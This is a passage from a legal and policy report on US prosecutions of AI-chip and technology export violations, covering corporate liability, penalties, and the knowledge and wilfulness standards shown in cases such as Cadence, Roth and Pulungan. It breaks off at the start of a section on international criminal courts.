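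Smugglers lie about who will use the goods, first to persuade the manufacturer to release them and later to get them through customs. In the Super Micro case, the alleged lies were aimed at the manufacturer's own compliance staff, who had to approve the orders, and two of the people accused of arranging them worked for the same company. In the test company's case, the false statement came from the customer, and the question is how the company's sales manager understood the warning signs. In either case, the paperwork helps prosecutors prove intent, since a person who believes a shipment is legal has little reason to lie about who will receive it.

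Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case prepared for inspections with thousands of dummy servers that did not work. The defendants allegedly displayed these replicas for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the Commerce Department inspection. They recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the credentials of the company's representatives against those the company submitted beforehand, and test whether the equipment runs.

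Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections, but GZERO Media reports that these are often done by local salespeople, who have an interest in the next sale. In Yuan's case, prosecutors say the inspectors worked on behalf of the Hong Kong logistics company that handled the chips, and that Yuan agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. He also allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to recover goods that federal officers had detained.

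Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators in the Los Angeles cases had to reconstruct the diversion from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip package, so that a verifier could measure how long the chip takes to answer through a nearby mobile mast. The delay would reveal whether somebody had moved the chip and was relaying its signal over 300 kilometres of fibre. A replica with a sticker on it would not pass this check. The system so far exists only in simulation.

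### Why prosecutors add other counts

Prosecutors add other counts to ECRA charges mainly because each count requires proof of something different. For an ECRA conviction, they must show that the item needed a licence for that destination and that the defendant acted wilfully. A jury that doubts either point may still convict on another count. Prosecutors don't need the extra counts to threaten a long sentence, since ECRA already allows 20 years in prison.

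The smuggling statute covers exporting goods contrary to any US law, as well as buying, hiding or moving them beforehand while knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. It therefore suits a case like Gong's, which involves warehouses and relabelling. Defendants conspire to defraud the United States if they agree to obstruct a government agency's work by deceit, for example by showing replicas to an export inspector, even if no money is involved. Prosecutors can prove that agreement without establishing where each server went.

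Under US law, sending money into or out of the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, can count as money laundering even if the money was obtained legally. A laundering charge also helps the government confiscate property involved in the payments. Prosecutors brought a laundering count against Lui but announced none in Operation Gatekeeper, despite the transfers from China.

Prosecutors and defendants can also bargain over less serious counts. Hsu pleaded guilty to offences carrying at most ten years, half the maximum under ECRA. The maximum depends on which statute prosecutors choose. The New York announcement lists a maximum of five years for conspiring to smuggle, while the Houston announcement lists ten for Gong's charge of the same name.

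Some commentators want heavier charges. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, argues that smugglers are in effect spies and that American citizens among them should also face treason charges. Prosecutors have not announced espionage or treason charges in any of these cases, and a treason charge would almost certainly fail. The US Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies, and American lawyers generally take "enemies" to mean countries in open hostilities with it. The espionage statutes would also be hard to apply, because they mainly concern secret defence information, and companies sell AI servers openly.

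### How much smuggling the charges cover

The same blog post reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which could be a third of the country's computing capacity. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The upper figure is more than five times the lower one, as one would expect when nobody has counted the chips and the estimate relies on indirect evidence.

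The price in Lui's case allows a rough conversion of Epoch's range into dollars. CBS News reports that his company allegedly bought 100 H100 servers for more than $22 million, or about $27,500 per chip with the usual eight chips per server. At that price, Epoch's range comes to between $8 billion and $44 billion. The Gatekeeper, Super Micro and Earthmade cases together allege at least $970 million in smuggled goods, or just under $3 billion if everything the Southeast Asian company bought ended up in China. The charges in these three cases would then cover between 2 and 37 per cent of the total. The share may be somewhat higher, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, which would make the smuggled total worth less than calculated here.

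Nvidia's reported sales to Singapore and China do not measure how many chips are smuggled. For years the company reported sales by billing location, and on that basis Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its chip sales in 2024. In November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which CBS News calculates moved an extra $7.9 billion of the 2024 total to China. Neither method records where the chips are, and Nvidia can legally sell less powerful products to Chinese customers. Chinese purchasing records are more direct evidence. According to GZERO Media, they show that research institutes and universities obtained restricted Nvidia chips throughout 2025 and into 2026, although they reveal little about the total.

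Another estimate, from the Financial Times and cited by Rajaraman and colleagues, is that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. This method misses any trade that left no evidence reporters could obtain, so it is more likely to undercount than to overcount. If the Super Micro allegations are true, a single group sent half the estimated amount to China in a few weeks of the same spring, so the estimate is probably too low unless that group dominated the trade.

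## When the company is guilty and when its employees are

Most defendants in the AI-chip cases are brokers, exporters or managers, although American prosecutors can also charge a large company for what its employees did. In earlier cases over technology sent to China and Iran, the company usually paid a penalty and none of its employees faced charges.

### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind, so a court has to treat some person's knowledge and intentions as the company's. In US federal law, that person can be almost any employee. The company is guilty if the employee committed the crime while doing his job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), when it upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its traffic managers had given to sugar shippers.

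A company can be convicted even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier who would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His managers had told him to stay out of the scheme, but the appeal court upheld the company's conviction. The employee must, however, have been trying to benefit the company. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), employees had falsified oil records for an outsider who was paying them, and an appeal court reversed the company's convictions because they had not been trying to help their employer.

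English law started from a much narrower rule. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager's failure to check a misleading price offer was not Tesco's own failure. Only the people who direct a company, roughly its board and any executives the board has given full control, counted as the company itself. This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because the directors of large companies rarely handle individual deals.

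Parliament changed the rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits such a crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his or her authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, so the rule does not cover crimes by an ordinary salesman. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending the rule to all offences.

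### Pleas and settlements

A company that pleads guilty has a criminal conviction, and the court can put it on probation. A company can avoid a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company meets agreed conditions. An administrative settlement with BIS also leaves the company without a conviction. Of the four resolutions below, two are guilty pleas and two are administrative settlements.

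| Company | Conduct and end user | Sum | Supervision | Individuals charged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZTE, plea, 2017 | Sending US-made telecoms equipment to Iran | $892 million, plus $300 million suspended; another $1 billion in 2018 | Independent monitor | None announced |
| Seagate, administrative, 2023 | Selling 7.4 million hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | Audits | None announced |
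| Cadence, plea, 2025 | Selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $140.6 million | Annual reports, no monitor | None announced |
| Applied Materials, administrative, 2026 | Sending chipmaking machines to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker | $252.5 million | Two internal audits | None announced |

### Cadence and its hidden customer

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, makes the hardware and software that engineers use to design chips. On 18 February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The listing cited supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day.

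Sales continued under another name, Central South CAD Center. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), the head of sales in China told colleagues that May to use this name in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Employees installed Cadence hardware on the university's campus, and some hid the customer's identity from compliance staff.

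Cadence was liable even though its compliance staff had been deceived, because the people who knew the truth were selling its products on its behalf. Under the old English rule, prosecutors would have struggled to convict the parent company for these sales. They would have had a better case over its conduct in late 2020. By then compliance staff had searched Cadence's records, found the customer's link to the university and ended the account. Cadence still agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, after senior executives had received a message describing the customer and Phytium as "effectively" the same company.

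The agreement lists 56 unlawful exports, 22 of them loans of hardware, while the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* gives the number as 59. The two sides valued everything delivered to the university at $45.3 million and treated this as the gain. The maximum criminal fine was twice the gain, or $90.6 million. Prosecutors reduced this by 20 per cent to $72.5 million and added forfeiture of the $45.3 million. BIS separately imposed penalties of more than $95 million.

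The penalties overlapped, because each agency counted some of what Cadence paid the other. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the combined total at more than $140.6 million. That is just over three times the $45.3 million value of the unlawful sales and loans, and a larger multiple of the profit, because the $45.3 million measures sales and market value before costs. But the forfeiture and the BIS penalty alone add up to $140.6 million, so the criminal fine did not increase the total. The criminal case added the forfeiture, three years' probation and a conviction.

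### Bigger penalties without a conviction

Applied Materials paid more than Cadence without any criminal charge. It partly assembled ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, in Massachusetts. Supply Chain Dive reports that its South Korean subsidiary then finished them and shipped them to SMIC. The Commerce Department had warned the company by letter in September 2020 that certain exports needed a licence, but Tom's Hardware reports that shipments continued until July 2022. The law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) values the equipment at about $126 million, which means BIS imposed the statutory maximum of twice the value.

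The settlement also includes a three-year denial of export privileges, according to Dibble, a lawyer at Bass, Berry & Sims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually suspends such an order while the company keeps its promises. Applied Materials said that the Justice Department had closed its investigation without taking action, TrendForce reports. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) calls the penalty the agency's second-highest ever, but that is true only if ZTE's payments are excluded.

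Seagate's $300 million penalty was larger still, but much smaller relative to its sales. It sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of hard drives in 2020 and 2021, after BIS had extended its rules to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Seagate said at the time that the rules did not cover its drives, while its two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei. A company that sincerely misreads a rule is not acting wilfully, which would have made a criminal case difficult. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales.

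ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had a far worse record. It admitted sending about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences, and obstructed the investigation by hiding later shipments from its own lawyers. As part of the 2017 deal, BIS suspended a seven-year denial order. ZTE then told BIS that it had disciplined 35 employees, when it had paid all but one of them their full bonuses. BIS activated the order in April 2018, and within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations because it could not get American parts.

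No fine in these cases had a comparable effect. But the US government lifted the order in July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team answerable to BIS for ten years. Governments may be reluctant to keep a penalty in place when it can close a major company.

Super Micro, whose co-founder now faces trial over AI servers, received a much smaller penalty. It pleaded guilty in 2006 over computer parts that had reached Iran through Dubai, and paid a $150,000 criminal fine and another $125,400 to BIS.

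### Huawei's trial

Huawei went to trial instead of settling. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted it on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiring to steal trade secrets and defrauding banks about its business in sanctioned countries. International Business Times UK's *Tech Giant Huawei Convicted of Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets* reports that the jury also convicted three subsidiaries. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and of conspiring to obstruct justice.

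Huawei's lawyer blamed isolated misdeeds on a few of its more than 200,000 employees. He told the jury, for instance, that Huawei had promptly fired a worker who photographed a rival's product at a trade show, according to Boston 25 News' *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*. This was a weak legal defence to most of the counts, because a company can be guilty of a crime committed by just one employee acting on its behalf. It was a better defence to the racketeering charge, because prosecutors used that charge to try to portray the whole company as a criminal operation. Jurors do not give reasons, so we don't know whether the argument persuaded them.

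No individual was on trial. Prosecutors had dropped their case against Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, under a deferred prosecution agreement. They still used a senior executive's deal, presumably hers, and told jurors that it would seal the company's fate, according to Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD*. Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is expected in September 2027, and penalties could reach billions of dollars, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). In April 2026, Huawei was also facing a second American criminal case, according to Bishop's *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall* (2026).

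### Leniency in exchange for evidence

Under the Justice Department's self-disclosure policy, by contrast, the company gives prosecutors evidence against its staff. The version that applied to Cadence required a company seeking full credit for cooperation to hand over everything it knew about the individuals responsible. If it also reported the possible crime promptly and fixed the cause, it could normally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine, although it had to give up its profits from the conduct. It could lose this advantage if senior managers were involved or the exports were especially sensitive.

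The policy worked as intended in a case against a salesman at MilliporeSigma, which supplies laboratory chemicals. The salesman had helped a customer pose as a member of a Florida university laboratory and send the company's products to China with false export papers. The company reported the matter, both men pleaded guilty, and in 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the company.

Cadence got no credit for disclosure because it did not come forward in time. The 20 per cent discount, worth about $18 million, was for cooperation and remediation. Prosecutors refused a bigger one because Cadence had not taken the initiative in obtaining some employees' messages or arranging interviews with certain staff in China. The plea agreement explicitly leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals. But the records that Cadence produced came from outside China, and the three employees whose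 conduct the agreement describes most fully are in China. Prosecutors cannot easily arrest them there, which makes evidence against them much less useful.

### Are the fines a cost of business?

Critics of corporate fines argue that a company can treat them as an expense. Cadence's $140.6 million fine was about 3 per cent of its 2024 revenue and came ten years after the first unlawful sale. If the $45.3 million in unlawful sales had been all profit, breaking the law would have paid off on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 32 per cent. At a profit margin of 30 per cent, that threshold falls to just under 10 per cent. A fine three times the sales is therefore a serious deterrent only if the government catches a fair share of offenders.

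The calculation also assumes that the company makes the decision, when a salesman may be making it. In 2020, commissions that may have come from the disguised account made up almost half of one Cadence employee's pay. Shareholders paid the penalty, and the employee kept the job until September 2024, more than three years after BIS's first subpoena. Unlike a fine on the company, the threat of prison would have given that employee a reason to refuse the business.

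Those who put compliance reform first can reply that convicting a salesman leaves his successor with the same commission plan and weak controls. Until 2019 Cadence had one export control officer for the whole company. When its compliance staff reviewed Chinese customers in 2020, they found the university's email addresses and campus in the company's own files. A proper check in 2015 would probably have stopped the sales, whatever the salespeople wanted. Some employees also break the law without knowing it, and prosecuting them would fail for lack of wilfulness. Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer interviewed by the research firm Kharon, attributed some of the violations in recent BIS cases to ignorance of the law.

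The reply is convincing for mistakes but less so for concealment. ZTE had promised reform and had a monitor, yet it still lied about punishing its staff. Cadence's compliance staff did their job in 2020, but the company then approved the transfer to Phytium. If someone knowingly hid the customer and prosecutors can reach that person, fining only the company leaves that person unpunished.

### The company that sold the servers

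Suppose the test company's sales manager knew the servers were going to China when he told the compliance officer the customer was fine. The company would be guilty under American law despite his lie, because selling servers was his job and the sale brought in $30 million. His commission would not change this, since he needed to act only partly for the company's benefit. Under the English approach, his knowledge would count against the company only if he ranked as a senior manager.

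This company would find it hard to treat a fine as an expense. If it makes 10 per cent on servers, it earned $3 million, and BIS could impose up to $60 million. At that maximum, the sale would be profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught were below 5 per cent. But the sales manager would not pay any of the fine, and he is in California, where the FBI can arrest him. The company would do best to report the sale before investigators found it and to hand over his messages. It should also give the compliance officer the power to stop an order, which she lacked.

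If he did not know, the case against both of them is much weaker. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. Prosecutors could use that ruling to combine the compliance officer's doubts about the data centre with whatever the broker had told the sales manager. But an ECRA conviction also requires wilfulness, and prosecutors cannot prove that the company acted wilfully by combining the knowledge of two employees who did not.

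## Knowledge and intent in dual-use cases

AI servers are dual-use items that banks, hospitals and universities buy for ordinary work, so a jury can't infer a crime from the sale alone. Prosecutors have to prove what the seller believed about the buyer and about the law. A compliance officer, a sales manager and a broker who handled the same order can therefore have different liability, depending on what each of them knew.

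### Five states of mind

| State of mind | Meaning | The broker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice | He overlooks the fact that the buyer's address is a private flat. |
| Recklessness | Noticing a serious risk and going ahead anyway | He thinks the buyer might send the servers to China, and sells them regardless. |
| Conscious avoidance | Deliberately not confirming a fact one believes is probably true | He believes the servers are going to China and cancels the site visit that would confirm it. |
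| Knowledge | Being aware of the fact | The buyer tells him that the servers are going to China. |
| Wilfulness | Acting while knowing that the conduct is unlawful | He ships the servers to China after his lawyer tells him that this needs a licence, which he does not have. |

Knowledge concerns facts, such as where the servers are going, whereas wilfulness concerns a person's understanding of the law. A broker could know everything about a shipment and still not act wilfully if he honestly believed that it needed no licence.

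### Why the same shipment can bring a fine but no conviction

ECRA's criminal penalty requires a violation to be willful, but the provision authorising administrative fines does not. An exporter who ships a server without a required licence by honest mistake can therefore be fined but not criminally convicted.

State of mind still affects the size of the fine, because ECRA allows the Commerce Department to consider culpability. In 2025 a BIS official said the agency planned larger penalties for exporters who ignored warning signs or failed to check their customers. The law firm WilmerHale reported the remark, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say* (2025).

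Some violations depend on knowledge even in an administrative case, such as selling an item while knowing that somebody intends to export it illegally. But the export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) explains that it includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will exist. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided them. The definition dates from 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, and resembles the test that American prosecutors use for bribes paid through agents.

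BIS relied on this broader definition in its settlement with Cadence, the chip-design company that had sold to a Chinese military university under another name. Finance staff had noticed that the supposed customer had no internet presence or credit history, and its address closely matched one on the university's campus. BIS thought such facts should have prompted more checks. In January 2019 Cadence had asked the customer for a written assurance that no prohibited user was involved, but the assurance did not reduce the penalty. The finance staff may not have known who the customer was, but in the criminal case prosecutors could point to employees who had deliberately hidden the university's name.

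It is unclear how high a "high probability" has to be. BIS's proposed rule *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) states that companies in practice treat anything more likely than not as highly probable. To avoid a fine, an exporter should probably do the same.

### What counts as wilful

Sillasse Bryan sold guns in Brooklyn without the federal licence that dealers need. He used straw purchasers in Ohio to obtain pistols and assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, according to LexPlug's summary of *Bryan v. United States* for law students. This was good evidence that he knew he was breaking the law, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew about the licensing rule. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), holding that "willfully" required him to know that his conduct was unlawful, but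 not which law he was breaking. The justices distinguished earlier cases about tax and banking rules, which are so technical that people could break them while doing something that seemed innocent.

An appeals court applied the same reasoning to exports in the case of John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth consulted on an Air Force project to control military drones with plasma actuators, devices that alter the airflow over a wing. The university's export control officer told him the project's data was controlled and he could not take it abroad. In May 2006 he went to China with a paper report, a flash drive and a laptop, all containing controlled data. Nobody opened the electronic files there. He had also given a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data or equipment, which can count as an export even inside the United States. A jury convicted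 him of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of illegal export.

Roth argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List, the US list of military goods and data that need an export licence. Martin (2011), writing for a three-judge panel in *United States v. Roth*, rejected this and upheld the convictions, holding that it was enough that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful. The trial judge had told the jury to acquit him if he had acted by mistake, through negligence or in the good-faith belief that he was obeying the law. Roth had an argument of this kind, because he had told the export control officer that the research was already public and therefore not controlled. But she looked into it and told him he was wrong before he left for China.

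In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to buy 100 American riflescopes and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He lied to his business associates about the quantity and the destination, and offered $1,000 each for scopes that cost $700 in shops. He did this because his clients had told him that the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia, though it had lifted the embargo in 2005. The scopes did need an export licence, but only because the State Department considered them "manufactured to military specifications". It had told the manufacturer about this decision but had not published it. A jury convicted Pulungan and the judge sentenced him to four years.

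Writing for an appeal court in Chicago, Easterbrook (2009) reversed the conviction in *United States v. Pulungan*. The government had conceded that "willfully" meant knowing that the scopes needed a licence, and its evidence did not show that Pulungan knew this. The lies and the messages about the embargo proved that he thought he was breaking a law, but that law no longer existed. Prosecutors also relied on printouts from a shop's website saying it could not export the scope. Easterbrook pointed out that Amazon had a similar notice for chocolate, and that a shop may refuse foreign orders for commercial reasons. Pulungan had spent 23 months in prison by the time of the reversal, some of it before his trial, as Easterbrook noted in a later opinion.

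This ruling is hard to reconcile with *Bryan*. Both men believed they were breaking the law and neither was shown to know about the licence, yet only Pulungan went free. The government's concession explains much of the difference, and Easterbrook expressly left open whether the concession was correct. But he also wrote that in a regulatory offence the defendant must know of the particular rule, which goes further than the Supreme Court did. Martin listed four other appeal courts that had required only general knowledge of illegality, and one that seemed to require knowledge of the list. The Supreme Court declined Roth's request to take up the question, according to Export Law Blog. In 2014 another appeal court upheld the conviction of Brian Bishop, an American embassy employee who had tried to ship ammunition to Jordan. McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014)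 explains that someone can act wilfully without knowing that an item is on a restricted list, provided he knows that exporting it is illegal.

A broker who lies because he thinks he is breaking some American export rule would be unwise to rely on *Pulungan*. The decision would help him more if he had lied for an unrelated reason, such as avoiding Malaysian tax, because intending to evade tax is not the same as intending to export without a licence.

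Defendants in AI-chip cases can make an argument that Roth could not. Martin reasoned that nobody exports military technology innocently, because only educated people with unusual access can do it. Anyone with enough money can buy and resell an AI server, and whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the chip's performance and the location of the buyer's parent company. A defence lawyer could argue that such rules are as technical as tax law, so prosecutors should have to prove that the defendant knew a licence was required. That argument is reasonable for a seller who traded openly but weak for one who swapped the labels on the boxes. Prosecutors can avoid the dispute if they have a message in which the defendant discusses the licence.

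### When not asking counts as knowing

The leading case on conscious avoidance, which American courts usually call "willful blindness", is a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied a fryer made by the French company SEB and supplied the copies to Sunbeam, which sold them in the United States. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe its patent. Pentalpha could be liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, and it denied knowing this.

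In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha and set out two requirements for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Justice Alito, who wrote the opinion, considered two of Pentalpha's choices revealing. The company had copied a fryer sold overseas, knowing that this model would carry no American patent markings, and had hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the product was a copy. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

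The court was deciding a civil case but borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggests that the two requirements could apply to every federal crime that involves knowledge. They are stricter than the export regulations' definition of knowledge, which requires awareness of a high probability but no deliberate step.

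Conscious avoidance can take the place of knowing where servers are going, but an ECRA conviction also requires wilfulness. It is less certain that a seller acts wilfully if he avoids asking a lawyer whether the sale is legal. Prosecutors could argue that Pentalpha, in *Global-Tech*, also avoided a legal question when it avoided learning whether the fryer had a patent. The defence could reply that the Supreme Court did not interpret the word "willfully" in that case.

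The sales manager in California is a borderline case between recklessness and knowledge. He knew about the compliance officer's doubts and told her the customer was fine. If he did not care whether this was true, he was reckless. If he believed the broker was supplying China and gave this answer to stop her from finding out, a jury could treat him as having known.

### Inferring intent from conduct

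Few sellers write down that they mean to break the law, so prosecutors usually infer intent from their behaviour. A good starting point is the eleven red flags for AI chips in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They include a customer who bought no such chips before the controls began in October 2022, a company with little or no online presence, an unknown installation address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space. BIS also recommends checking when the customer was founded and who owns it, and visiting the data centre or sending an independent auditor.

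None of these signs proves a crime. A genuine start-up building its first data centre would match at least one of them and might match several. The seller's response after noticing a sign matters more. BIS's general guidance lets a seller rely on a customer's statements unless red flags appear, but it bans deliberate ignorance, including cutting off information that would normally reach the seller. Ignoring a red flag may be evidence that the seller had "reason to know" of a violation, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*. Such evidence helps BIS more than it helps a prosecutor, who must also prove wilfulness.

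False paperwork is strong evidence that the seller knew who the real customer was. It is weaker evidence of what he knew about the law, since people also lie to protect a trade secret or avoid tax. But the lie can itself be a violation, because ECRA prohibits false statements to the US government in connection with an export, including those made indirectly through someone else.

Coded messages are most useful to prosecutors when they include the reason for the code. Cadence's head of sales in China cited sensitivity as the reason for disguising the university's name. Pulungan's emails also explained his secrecy, but the explanation helped his defense because it concerned a different law from the one he was charged with violating.

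Odd routing is ambiguous on its own. BIS treats it as a red flag when the shipping papers list a freight forwarder, or another business with no use for AI servers, as the final recipient. But many lawful goods pass through Singapore because it is a major port. Easterbrook thought that secrecy like Pulungan's might have been enough for a jury if Indonesia had not recently been under an embargo.

Ignored warnings are the best evidence of wilfulness because they can show that the defendant knew both the facts and the rule. The case against Roth depended heavily on the export control officer's advice. The compliance officer in California warned the sales manager about the data centre but not about a licence, so her message is weaker evidence of wilfulness.

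**Lies to inspectors** suggest that the defendant knew the truth would cause trouble. The dummy servers that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro-linked case would be such evidence. But an inspection usually happens after the goods have left, so the prosecutor must also show that the defendant knew at the time of the export that it was illegal.

The law firm McGuireWoods calls self-disclosure one of the best ways to show that a violation was not wilful. It also warns that the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting companies that report their own violations does not protect individuals.

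### One sale of 500 servers

Suppose that in April 2026 the broker sells 500 servers, already in Malaysia, for $150 million to a Malaysian company that opened in January. The company has Malaysian owners and a suitable data centre, and it promises in writing to keep the servers there. He visits the site and finds nothing wrong. In July the company secretly ships the servers to China. The company has broken American law but the broker has not, because his sale needed no licence and he had no reason to expect the shipment.

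Now suppose that the company has a parent in Shenzhen and showed the broker forged ownership papers. His sale did need a licence under the rule on Chinese-owned buyers, which BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. BIS could fine him up to $300 million, although the forgery would be a good reason to ask for much less. He could not be guilty of a crime, because he did not know about the parent.

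If the broker knew about the buyer's Chinese parent company, the case would depend on what he believed the law required. In January 2025 BIS moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in other countries into a new worldwide licensing rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. A broker who honestly misunderstood this in April 2026 could owe a fine, but he would not have acted wilfully. From June onwards, a jury would have more reason to doubt that such a mistake was honest.

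In the earlier example, the buyer with Malaysian owners might have a data centre that can power only 50 of the 500 servers. If the broker never checks, he is negligent, but that is not a crime. BIS would also struggle to fine him. Because the sale needed no licence, BIS would have to show that he was aware of a high probability of an illegal shipment.

If the seller notices the shortage of power and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other servers are going to China, he is reckless. He is probably still not liable, since one in four is not a high probability on any ordinary reading. Four in five would be, and BIS could then fine him for selling the servers with "knowledge" of an intended violation. Administrative liability begins somewhere between those two figures.

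Criminal liability requires more than suspicion. Suppose a seller thinks there is a four-in-five chance that his customer will send the servers to China, and he cancels a site visit to avoid seeing the empty racks. A jury could treat him as knowing where the servers were going, but prosecutors would still have to prove he knew the shipment would be illegal. If his lawyer had also told him so in a letter, prosecutors would have evidence of everything they need to prove.

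### Should recklessness be enough?

Critics of the wilfulness standard can object that it lets reckless sellers escape conviction. A broker who makes ten sales, each with a one-in-four chance of diversion to China, should expect two or three to be diverted. Yet he would probably not be guilty of an offence in any of them, and he has a financial reason to stop asking questions before his suspicion becomes a belief. If recklessness were enough to convict him, as it would be under some draft AI laws, he would have to investigate or turn down the sale.

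Defenders of the standard reply that a lower one would punish honest mistakes about goods with mostly lawful uses. Many new data-centre companies in Southeast Asia are legitimate, and their orders can raise the same red flags as a smuggler's. A seller who faced prison for misjudging one such company might refuse to supply any of them. Jurors would also already know that the servers had reached China, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time.

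In 2004, BIS proposed lowering the standard of knowledge required for fines. It would have treated sellers as knowing whatever a reasonable person in their position would have concluded was more likely than not. In return, sellers could have reported red flags to BIS before shipping and explained how they had resolved them. If BIS agreed, and they had told it everything, they would have been safe from enforcement over those red flags. BIS expected to take up to 45 days to respond. The new definition of knowledge would not have applied to criminal liability. BIS (2006) withdrew the proposal after public comments and a review of its existing rules.

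The reply is convincing against a negligence standard but less so against recklessness, at least for large orders. A reckless seller has noticed the danger, so his mistake is not innocent. Visiting a data centre costs very little compared with a $150 million sale. A recklessness offence limited to orders of that size, with a way to get BIS's approval in advance, would put few honest sellers at risk.

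Governments can also reach careless sellers by requiring licences for more destinations. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required permission to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026. The November 2026 rule imposed this requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. A seller who now ships to Malaysia without a required licence can be fined whatever he believed about the buyer. To convict him, prosecutors would need to prove only that he knew the shipment was illegal, not that he knew the servers were going on to China.

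## Why no international court can try weapons development

The smuggling cases so far all rest on national law, which is of little use against a supplier who stays in a country whose government tolerates his sales. An international court would not depend on that government, but no existing international court can try anyone merely for developing or selling a weapon. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can try only people who commit atrocities or help to commit them.

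### International crimes, treaty crimes and broken promises

International crimes are those that international law itself punishes, such as genocide or the aggressive war tried at Nuremberg. *Twelve Years On*, a 2023 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, argues that these crimes differ from others because states overwhelmingly agree that they are morally heinous.

Hijacking an aircraft, by contrast, is a treaty crime, tried in national courts rather than an international one. States have agreed to make hijacking a crime in their own law, and a state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors (the "extradite-or-prosecute" duty).

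When Libya ordered centrifuges, the state breached its promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to seek nuclear weapons. Libya had to answer for that to the IAEA and to other governments, but the officials who placed the order did not have to answer to any international court.

### The Rome Statute covers the use of weapons

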